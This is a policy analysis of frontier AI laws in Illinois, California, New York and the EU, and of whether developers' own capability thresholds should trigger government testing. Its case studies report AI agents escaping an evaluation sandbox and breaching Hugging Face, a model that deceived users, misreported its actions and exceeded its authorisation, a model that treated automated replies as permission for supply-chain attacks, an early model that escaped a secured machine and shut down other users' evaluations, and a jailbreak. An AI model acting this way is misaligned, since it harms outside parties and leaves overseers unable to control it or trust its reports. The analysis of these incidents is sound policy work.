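Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), its central requirement is that large frontier developers create, implement, publish and annually update a framework on catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risk assessment, safeguards, third-party evaluations and internal use. Developers who make material changes to it must publish them with a justification within 30 days.

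According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The duty to publish and implement a framework may not start until 1 January 2028, the date given in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also sets requirements for the auditor's competence, for conflicts of interest and for publishing a report.

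The audit is due every year, whether or not a company's models have crossed any thresholds. This makes it hard to avoid, because a company cannot postpone it by deciding that a model falls just short. But the audit may come months after the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, and a yearly audit would probably not have fallen within that period.

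Unlike a model tester, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. The auditor might find that the company skipped an evaluation it had promised, or released a model without the safeguards in its framework. But if the company set the threshold too high and followed its procedures, the auditor could find full compliance even though the model was dangerous. The auditor's access to records could still make it riskier for a company to overlook an inconvenient test result.

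Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that companies must make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, so that claims about models are easier to verify. This could help outsiders compare what companies say about thresholds.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. Lawmakers had based their requirements on voluntary frameworks, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes OpenAI's new framework as expressly designed to align with the three state laws. A company that knew its thresholds would trigger government testing might also write them with that consequence in mind.

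Dunne (2026) sees the three laws as an apparently coordinated set in which California provides transparency, New York provides incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois provides the audit. Similar bills have appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks.

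AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to keep detailed capability thresholds out of statutes, but a weaker one for leaving out government testing, since a testing body could update its methods without a new law.

### The European Union

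The EU combines a threshold set by legislators, the AI Act's compute presumption, with others that companies set for themselves. The presumption's threshold of 10^25 operations is lower than California's (DLA Piper, 2025), so it covers more models.

Under Article 52 of the act, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this amount of computation, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above that level. Once a model is classified this way, the act's duties for such models apply whether or not it has crossed any threshold the company set.

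The act relies on companies' own thresholds through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the act, while other companies must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

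Signatories write a safety and security framework containing "systemic risk tiers", which are much like capability thresholds. They must define tiers for four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though the company may add other metrics, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin for errors in its tests. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must take further measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model.

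These rules are more specific than California's. Anthropic, for instance, has no cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but as a signatory it needs cyber tiers in its EU framework. The company still decides how high to set each tier. It gives the Commission's AI Office the framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it, so the Commission learns of a changed threshold much sooner than California's law requires companies to tell the public. The public may get only a summary. Signatories must also describe whether and how input from governments affects their decisions to develop or release a model, but they don't have to seek that input.

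### External evaluators and the Commission's powers

The Code has stricter rules on outside testing than the state laws do. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Signatories may omit the independent tests in two situations.

The company does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has been through a suitable risk assessment. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The company can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

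Crossing a tier does not itself trigger this testing, though the two will often coincide because a model that reaches a new tier will rarely be as safe as its predecessor. A signatory may also need outside evaluation for a model that crosses no tier if it is riskier than earlier ones. The evaluators can be private, so the Code does not guarantee that a government body will examine the model.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model in two situations:

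- It wants to check whether the company complies with the act, and the information it has requested is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at that level.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

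The Commission's testing power is the strongest in the four laws, but the Commission decides whether to use it, and no event in a company's framework requires it to. If a company reported that its model had reached the highest tier, officials might well ask questions, and the panel might issue an alert. The company would have no automatic duty to submit the model for testing or to delay the release while the Commission decided.

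### Does any law use a company's threshold to trigger government testing?

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Must the framework exist?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| **Must the company publish it?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | A summary where necessary; the AI Office gets the full text |
| **Must the company follow it?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to; the Commission enforces the underlying act |
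| **Who must examine the company or model?** | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | An independent auditor, every year | External evaluators, with two exceptions; the Commission if it chooses |
| **Does crossing the company's threshold trigger government testing?** | No | No | No | No |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

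No law in force requires government testing when a model crosses a threshold its developer set, and the New York and Illinois laws will not require it when they take effect. Congress has not passed such a requirement either. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed mandatory testing before deployment among the ideas for federal legislation.

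California's SB 53 already requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds publicly and follow their frameworks. To make those thresholds trigger mandatory government testing, the state would also have to require developers to declare promptly when a model crosses one, name a body able to test the model, and bar its release until the tests were complete.

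## The argument for making company thresholds a legal trigger

The argument for requiring government testing whenever a model crosses its developer's own threshold has five premises:

1. The developer is the first to know what its model can do.
2. The developer's thresholds mark the dangers that call for government testing.
3. The developer will recognise that a model has crossed a threshold and declare it in time.
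4. The threshold, and the consequence of crossing it, stay fixed long enough to bind the developer.
5. Attaching a legal duty to the threshold does not undermine premises 2 to 4.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If an intelligence agency usually learned of dangerous capabilities first, it would be simpler to have the agency start the tests. If the thresholds missed a danger, a company could obey the law and still release a dangerous model untested. A declaration after release would come too late. And if a company could rewrite its threshold the week before a release, the law would bind only companies that wanted to obey it. The fifth premise matters because companies wrote their current thresholds when crossing one did not trigger a compulsory government test. They may write thresholds and test models differently once a declaration can delay them by a month.

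A rule with several moderately reliable parts can also easily miss half of its targets. As an invented example, suppose thresholds cover 80 percent of the models that need testing, companies declare 80 percent of those models' threshold crossings in time, and the threshold is still in force in 80 percent of those cases. The rule then catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the models that need testing. If the legal duty itself lowers each figure to 70 percent, the rule catches about 34 percent.

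### Rules that firms write and the state enforces

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a similar approach to corporate crime in his 1982 article *Enforced Self-Regulation*, which discussed partial examples in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. He developed the idea with the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes it as a middle path between leaving firms to regulate themselves and having the state write every rule.

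Under enforced self-regulation, the state requires each firm to write its own rules. An agency then approves them or sends them back. The firm is responsible for enforcing the approved rules, and the state enforces them if the firm does not.

Ayres and Braithwaite use company accounts as an example. Many countries require accounts to be "true and fair", but a company on trial can usually find an expert to defend its methods. A detailed national standard would be easier to enforce, but no single standard suits both a backyard business and a multinational bank. They therefore propose that each company write its own specific accounting rules. Once an agency had approved the rules, breaking them would be an offence by definition.

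A statute that required testing of "dangerous" models would invite argument over which models qualify, while one that listed particular test scores might be out of date within months. A company's capability threshold can be more specific than the word "dangerous", and the company can revise it faster than a legislature can revise a list of scores.

Ayres and Braithwaite expect several other advantages. If researchers discovered a new industrial carcinogen, an agency could immediately tell every firm to write stricter rules, and most firms would start following their new rules while the agency argued with the rest. Braithwaite also found, in studies of more than fifty large companies, that firms' rules tend to cover more hazards than government rules. The same seems to be true of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all track automated AI research, which California's definition of catastrophic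 risk does not mention.

People may also take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. One Australian drug company executive said that if his company fudged research results, it was the Health Department's job to find out. Ayres and Braithwaite hope a firm that writes its own rules will find this attitude harder to defend, though they concede that the firm will be less committed to the rules if the agency has rejected its first draft.

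They say delegation to firms should be "neither wholesale nor unconditional". Under their proposal, the legislature sets a minimum that every firm's rules must meet. For coal mining, it could forbid the agency to approve any company's rules unless they guarantee better safety than the existing statute, or tell the agency to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. Outside groups, such as unions or consumer organisations, take part in the negotiations. The agency also needs severe penalties in reserve so that firms listen when it starts with persuasion. *Regulatory Theory*, a later collection, likewise describes enforced self-regulation as giving the state a central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

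The American state laws on AI frameworks do not require an official to approve a company's thresholds. A law that used these thresholds as triggers would let companies write their own rules, as enforced self-regulation does, but without the official approval that protects the public from badly written ones.

### Making firms plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) covers a broader group of laws. Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them. A regulator can instead tell the firm which equipment or methods to use, or set a result it must meet, such as a maximum level of pollution.

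American food safety rules attach legal duties to limits that companies set themselves. A meat processor must write a plan that identifies the points in production where it can control a hazard and sets a limit for each. If it exceeds a limit, it must find and correct the cause and keep the affected products off the market. The Department of Agriculture does not approve the plan in advance, but it can inspect the records and take its own samples.

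These limits are much like self-set triggers, because the firm chooses the number and crossing it creates a legal duty. But government inspection does not depend on the number, so a processor that chose a bad limit would still be inspected. Federal law requires continuous inspection of meat plants, and the department also tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* against its own standards.

Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to be most useful when no single method suits all firms, because the firms differ or their technology changes quickly, and when it is hard or expensive for the government to measure the results it cares about. Frontier AI meets both conditions. Developers change their methods often, and nobody can reliably measure how much a new model raises the probability of a catastrophe.

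The government must also be able to change what is profitable for the firm. In Coglianese and Lazer's simple model of this, the firm first decides whether to plan, which costs *C*. If it plans, it then decides whether to carry out the plan for a payoff of *M*, which may be negative. It expects a penalty of *P₁* if it doesn't plan, and *P₂* if it plans but doesn't follow through.

The firm will carry out its plan if *M* is greater than −*P₂*, that is, if carrying it out costs less than the penalty. It will make a plan if its expected payoff minus *C* is greater than −*P₁*.

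Suppose planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a way to save $1 million. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10 percent chance of revealing a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected payoff becomes $100,000 − $200,000, or −$100,000. The firm would now rather not plan, unless the penalty for failing to do so is large enough.

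An AI company's planning includes testing its models for dangerous capabilities. A law that made companies wait while the government ran its own tests, but didn't require the companies to test, would discourage them from doing so.

Massachusetts has had some success with a law that requires firms to plan how they could reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but doesn't require them to carry out those plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But using fewer chemicals can save a firm money, so its interests partly overlap with the public's. An AI company has less to gain from holding back a finished model for testing.

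When these interests conflict, Coglianese and Lazer think the regulator needs to see the firm's data, understand it and check what the firm does afterwards. A 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, found that food inspectors typically lacked the expertise to judge plans for controlling microbes. Frontier AI is probably harder to judge, and the main American testing centre is small.

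Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think such strategies can produce good results, but that these are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them. If the same is true of AI, company thresholds would be better as one of several triggers for testing than as the only one.

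### The best case for the rule

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most prominent call to give company frameworks legal force. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should scale up AI systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He does not think any company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He therefore wants commitments like the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

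Pachocki's proposal goes further than a testing trigger in one way, because he wants to limit development as well as release. But he wants shared bars, and does not propose that each company's own threshold decide when the government tests its models.

The companies' policy proposals do not ask for this either. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the testing centre has enough staff and equipment. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Governments, rather than companies acting alone, would set the rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, complains that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing severe risks, and wants democratically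 accountable standards to replace those rules.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold might make sense later. Covered companies would have to follow their own frameworks and certify every year that they had done so. However, Anthropic states that "self-assessment is not enough" and would also require independent evaluators with access to the most capable models.

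The case for using company thresholds anyway is mostly practical. The frameworks exist now, while officials might need years to agree on their own thresholds. A company that has publicly described a capability as dangerous can hardly object that testing a model with that capability is unreasonable. The government would also spend its limited time on models that worry the people who built them, and harmless models could go on sale without delay.

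Companies can also declare early, as OpenAI did when it warned about Astra 27 days before releasing it, while the model was still unfinished. A law could require companies to send such warnings to a testing body along with the model, and punish those that hid them. Even if some companies wrote weak thresholds, the government would see more models before release than it does under voluntary testing, and its staff would gain experience before Congress gave them a larger job.

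This is a good argument for using company thresholds in a first law, but a weaker one for relying on them permanently, since their main advantage over government thresholds is that they already exist.

### What developers know and what governments know

A developer has access to its model before anyone else. It knows that the model exists, can test unfinished versions and can see what the model does without safeguards. It also has the training records and knows how its own staff use the model. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A government without access to the model would therefore have little evidence of what it can do.

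But a developer with early access may still not understand its model. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". He writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments and that the results sometimes surprise the company. As models overtake people in more areas, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable they are.

One of OpenAI's main tools for studying its models is also becoming less reliable. The company monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a problem. Newer models mix this reasoning with messages and tool use, are better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI may therefore find a future model harder to understand than Astra.

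A more accurate first premise is that the developer is the first able to find out what its model can do. Whether it finds out depends on how thoroughly it investigates and how good its tests are.

Governments know more than companies about some of the dangers. OpenAI says the federal government has resources that no company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence, expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers for running sensitive tests.

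Suppose a company finds that its model can reliably help with one difficult step in making a pathogen. The company considers this a modest risk because an attacker would still have to complete several other steps. An intelligence agency might know that a particular group has completed all the others and is stuck on this one. The model's capability is the same in both assessments, but the agency has a much better reason to test it before release. The company could not have written a threshold for this case because it did not know about the group.

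A government body that tests several companies' models can also compare them, while each company knows about its competitors' unreleased work only from rumours and announcements.

So the first premise is roughly true of capabilities and much less true of dangers. It supports requiring the developer to notify the government, since nobody else can do so as early. But it is a weak reason to let the developer choose how capable a model must be before the government tests it, because that choice depends on how much harm the capability could do. To justify giving developers that choice, the argument has to rely on the second premise, that company thresholds mark the right dangers.

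### Two equally capable models

If companies set their own triggers, equally dangerous models can also be treated differently. Suppose companies A and B each build a model that, in the same test, breaks into 40 of 100 well-protected computer systems without help. A's framework sets its cyber threshold at 30 systems and B's sets it at 60, so only A's model would trigger mandatory government testing.

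A has to declare a crossing and wait for a thirty-day government evaluation, so it cannot release its model until 31 March. B can release its own on 1 March. If each model would earn $5 million a day, A's stricter threshold costs it $150 million. The public gains little from the delay, because criminals can get the same hacking ability from B from 1 March.

The existing frameworks could produce this result without any difference in numbers, since Anthropic's has no cyber threshold at all.

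Ayres and Braithwaite defend unequal rules, drawing on work by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. As a regulator tightens a standard, the cost of obeying it rises steeply while the expected penalty for breaking it stays about the same, so more firms choose to break it. At some point, a stricter standard makes overall performance worse. That point differs between firms, so a regulator can sometimes protect the public better by demanding more from firms that can comply cheaply, such as a company building a new factory, than from firms with old equipment.

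This does not justify treating A and B differently. Their costs may be identical, and A faces a test only because it was more cautious when it wrote its framework. Anthropic argues that a regulator should hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. Self-set triggers would often violate that principle.

Courts would probably not strike down the law for this reason alone, because the US Constitution gives legislatures wide freedom to treat businesses differently in economic regulation. The problem is mainly one of policy, because the law would penalize companies for being cautious and the government would test the wrong selection of models.

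Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of default rules could reduce the unfairness. An agency would write a strict threshold that applied to every company except those that persuaded the agency to approve a different one. If the default were 30 systems, B would have to explain why its models should not be tested until they could break into 60. Pistillo would have standards bodies define a common set of "precursory capabilities", the component skills that lead to dangerous ones, for company frameworks to adopt by reference. Either reform would treat A and B more equally because they would no longer set their thresholds entirely by themselves.

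### Can a private document create a public duty?

Since the 1930s, US courts have been wary of laws that give public power to private parties. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which industry groups proposed codes of fair competition and the president approved them. A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, it struck down a law that bound all coal producers to maximum working hours agreed between the producers of most of the country's coal and representatives of most of the miners. The Court objected particularly to giving some companies power over competitors with opposing interests.

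Later decisions allowed more private involvement in regulation. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a law under which compulsory federal tobacco inspection could begin at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voting approved. It did so because Congress had written the inspection rules itself and left only their start to the vote. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a new coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because a federal agency kept the final decision.

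The tobacco case is a useful comparison for AI because a private decision also determined when government inspection began. Congress would likewise write the AI testing law, choose the testing body, and set the deadline and penalties. The company's framework would determine only whether its own model had to be tested.

The company binds only itself, which is also the main reply to the objection that the trigger delegates government power to a private company. The law in *Carter Coal* let some producers impose rules on others, whereas an AI company's threshold would impose nothing on its competitors. The company itself would have trouble claiming that a threshold it wrote subjected it to an abuse of private power.

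The reply seems to answer the objection from *Carter Coal*, although no court has ruled on a law of this kind. State constitutions also limit delegation, some more strictly than the federal Constitution. A company could also argue that a phrase such as "significant help" is too vague to support a fine, but it would be attacking its own wording.

However, a company that raises its threshold also affects the public, which loses a test. The delegation cases mostly protect people from private coercion, so a court might not see this loss as a constitutional problem. The loss is still a good reason for the government to have the final say over the threshold's text.

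Federal agencies already have a way to handle private documents that change. When an agency incorporates a private technical standard into a regulation, it must specify a particular edition, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency adopts it. An AI law could likewise bind each company to the edition of its framework on file with the government, and give a new edition legal effect only after an official approves it. This would also restore the approval step in Ayres and Braithwaite's design.

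Requiring regulatory approval would lose some of the speed that makes company rules attractive, and the regulator would have to keep up with frequent revisions. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

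## Do company thresholds cover the cases that need testing?

The argument's second premise is that companies' thresholds identify the dangers that call for government testing. Four events in 2026 help to test this premise. In two, companies held back models. In another, the US government restricted access to a model, and in the fourth, a company's AI agents broke into another company's systems.

If a law based on those thresholds had already been in force, would it have required testing before release in each case, and early enough to matter? The four events attracted attention because something went wrong or somebody intervened, so they can reveal gaps in the thresholds but not how often thresholds work. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical two days before releasing it, so the law would have required testing for the danger that worried the company.

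### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without help. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts.

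Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold and did not require the company to withhold the model. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision to do so "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

A trigger based on Anthropic's thresholds might still have fired for other reasons. Anthropic considered its sabotage threshold applicable to the model. That threshold covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have enough access and independence to seriously damage it. Anthropic was also unsure whether the model had reached the lower chemical and biological threshold, and applied that threshold's protections anyway. It concluded that the model had not reached the thresholds for new weapons or automated research, though it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

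A law triggered by any company threshold would therefore have required a test. But the sabotage threshold also applied to some of Anthropic's earlier models, so the law would not have singled out the one Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. A law that required cyber tests only after a model crossed a cyber threshold would not have required one for that model.

Government organisations tested the model anyway, because Anthropic gave it to several outside groups to examine its cyber abilities and other risks. In one outside test, an early version completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of an industrial control system.

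### The June export-control order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the department relied on national-security export controls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order covered people inside and outside the United States, and that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

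Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two configurations of the same model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use.

The order reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. According to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026), the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House worried about China using the model. Anthropic suggested the order was a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The order has not been published, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the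 Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so the government's exact reasoning is unknown.

If this account is right, the government acted because of a weakness in the safeguards. Amazon's report did not change the model's capabilities, but it gave the government reason to think that the wrong people could use them. Such evidence does not affect whether a model crosses a capability threshold.

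If the model had crossed a threshold before release, government testers could have attacked its safeguards then and perhaps found the same jailbreak. But testers cannot find every jailbreak, and a jailbreak discovered later would not make the model cross the threshold again.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the agents were trying to complete the task OpenAI had given them and compromised other outside accounts along the way.

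A trigger at OpenAI's Critical level would have come too late. OpenAI first warned on 7 August that a model might be Critical, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treated that warning and the breach as separate developments. A trigger at High could have applied earlier if the agents' models had reached that level. But a duty to test before release does not require a company to test a model before using it internally.

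Rewording the threshold would not have solved this. A company usually learns that a model has crossed a threshold by evaluating it, and these agents escaped during an evaluation. A trigger that depends on an evaluation's results cannot prevent harm during the evaluation.

OpenAI responded by improving containment and monitoring, having concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxes, the closed computer environments where it tests models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal uses that involve tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

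### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not report its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking first, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

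The model had meanwhile become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent persist through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends. An agent that tries to overcome every obstacle may also try to get around a missing permission.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The model's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two categories. OpenAI therefore released Critical models both before and after GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 was presumably about as capable, so its capability rating does not explain why OpenAI held it back.

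If the law required a test for every new model above the threshold, GPT-6.1 would probably have needed one. If it required a test only when a company's models first reached a new level, it would have covered GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.1. Because OpenAI made its decision before any release, even the broader rule would have added a second opinion without preventing any harm.

| Case | Date in 2026 | Stated or reported reason | Would a threshold trigger have fired? | Before the harm or decision? |
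|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | Internal use from 24 February; limited release on 7 April | Ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws | Not for cyber; probably for sabotage, and possibly for known weapons | Possibly before the release decision, but not necessarily before incidents in internal use |
| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | 12 June | National security, reportedly after a jailbreak | Not because of the jailbreak | Only if another threshold had led to an earlier test |
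| **Hugging Face breach** | July | Agents escaped an internal evaluation | Not at Critical; possibly at High | No, because the duty applied only before release |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | 28 September | Exceeding its authorisation and misreporting its work | Probably, if every model above the threshold needed a test | Possibly, but for its cyber abilities |

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

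Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation. A locksmith and a burglar may be equally good at opening locks, but the burglar is more likely to use that skill to break into a house. Most company thresholds describe capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was mainly one of propensity.

Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it for a dangerous propensity to attack targets outside the scope of its task. AISI gave the model a security-testing task in a simulated environment, with no live systems involved, and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. It was most interested in supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI published the result on 28 September.

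Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

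These percentages measure propensity and capability together, because a model must both attempt an attack and succeed. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30 percent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21 percent of its attempts and Astra in 97 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol would then complete attacks in 6.3 percent of runs and Astra in about 29 percent, and the difference would come entirely from capability.

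Another AISI test suggests that skill explains some of it. In December AISI reported that it had told models to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Because the models were told to attack, the test mostly measured capability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

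OpenAI, however, concluded from its own tests that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, because a model may break rules less often than another across many ordinary tasks but more often in one kind of security exercise. AISI also warned that Astra may have behaved differently if it noticed signs of a simulation.

A better-behaved model can be more dangerous. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning its behaviour came closest to what the company intended, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Tests of its propensity to misbehave, taken alone, suggested less risk than with Opus 4.6. But staff gave the more capable model harder tasks with less supervision, and it could do more damage when it misbehaved. If a model is half as likely to act recklessly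 on each task but performs four times as many tasks unsupervised, it will act recklessly twice as often.

This makes it hard to write a propensity threshold that would work as a trigger. A legislature could require testing if a model exceeded its instructions in more than, say, 1 percent of trials, but the result would depend heavily on which trials were used. A developer can also change a model's propensities with further training, without changing its capabilities much. Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times after seeing bad behaviour, and found no comparably severe incidents in the final version. A test of an early version could therefore be out of date by release.

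A capability trigger can still lead to useful tests of propensity, because it only has to select the model, and testers can then look for dangers the threshold does not mention. Under such a rule, OpenAI's Critical cyber level could have sent GPT-6.1 Astra to a government body to test whether the model stayed within its authorisation. The law would have to give testers this wider task, since a company might otherwise provide only what they needed to check the model's cyber abilities.

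A threshold that describes the wrong danger is less of a problem when it selects more models. But if every new frontier model crosses some threshold, company thresholds do little to narrow down which models are tested. A law requiring tests of all new frontier models would cover the same cases without relying on companies' wording.

### Release and internal use

A duty to test a model before release protects customers and the public from harm after release, but it does much less about harm while the company is training, testing or using the model internally.

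Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before its limited release. The company had reviewed an early version for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff on 24 February, its first such review. It later admitted that it had not understood how much risk these early versions posed.

In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. When another researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. A government test scheduled shortly before 7 April would have come after most of these incidents.

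A law could also require testing before internal use, as some bills propose. This might have delayed the early versions of Mythos Preview, but the testers might not have found the problem. Anthropic's automated tests could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents occurred. Government testers would probably have had similar difficulty, and they would have known less about how Anthropic's staff would use the model.

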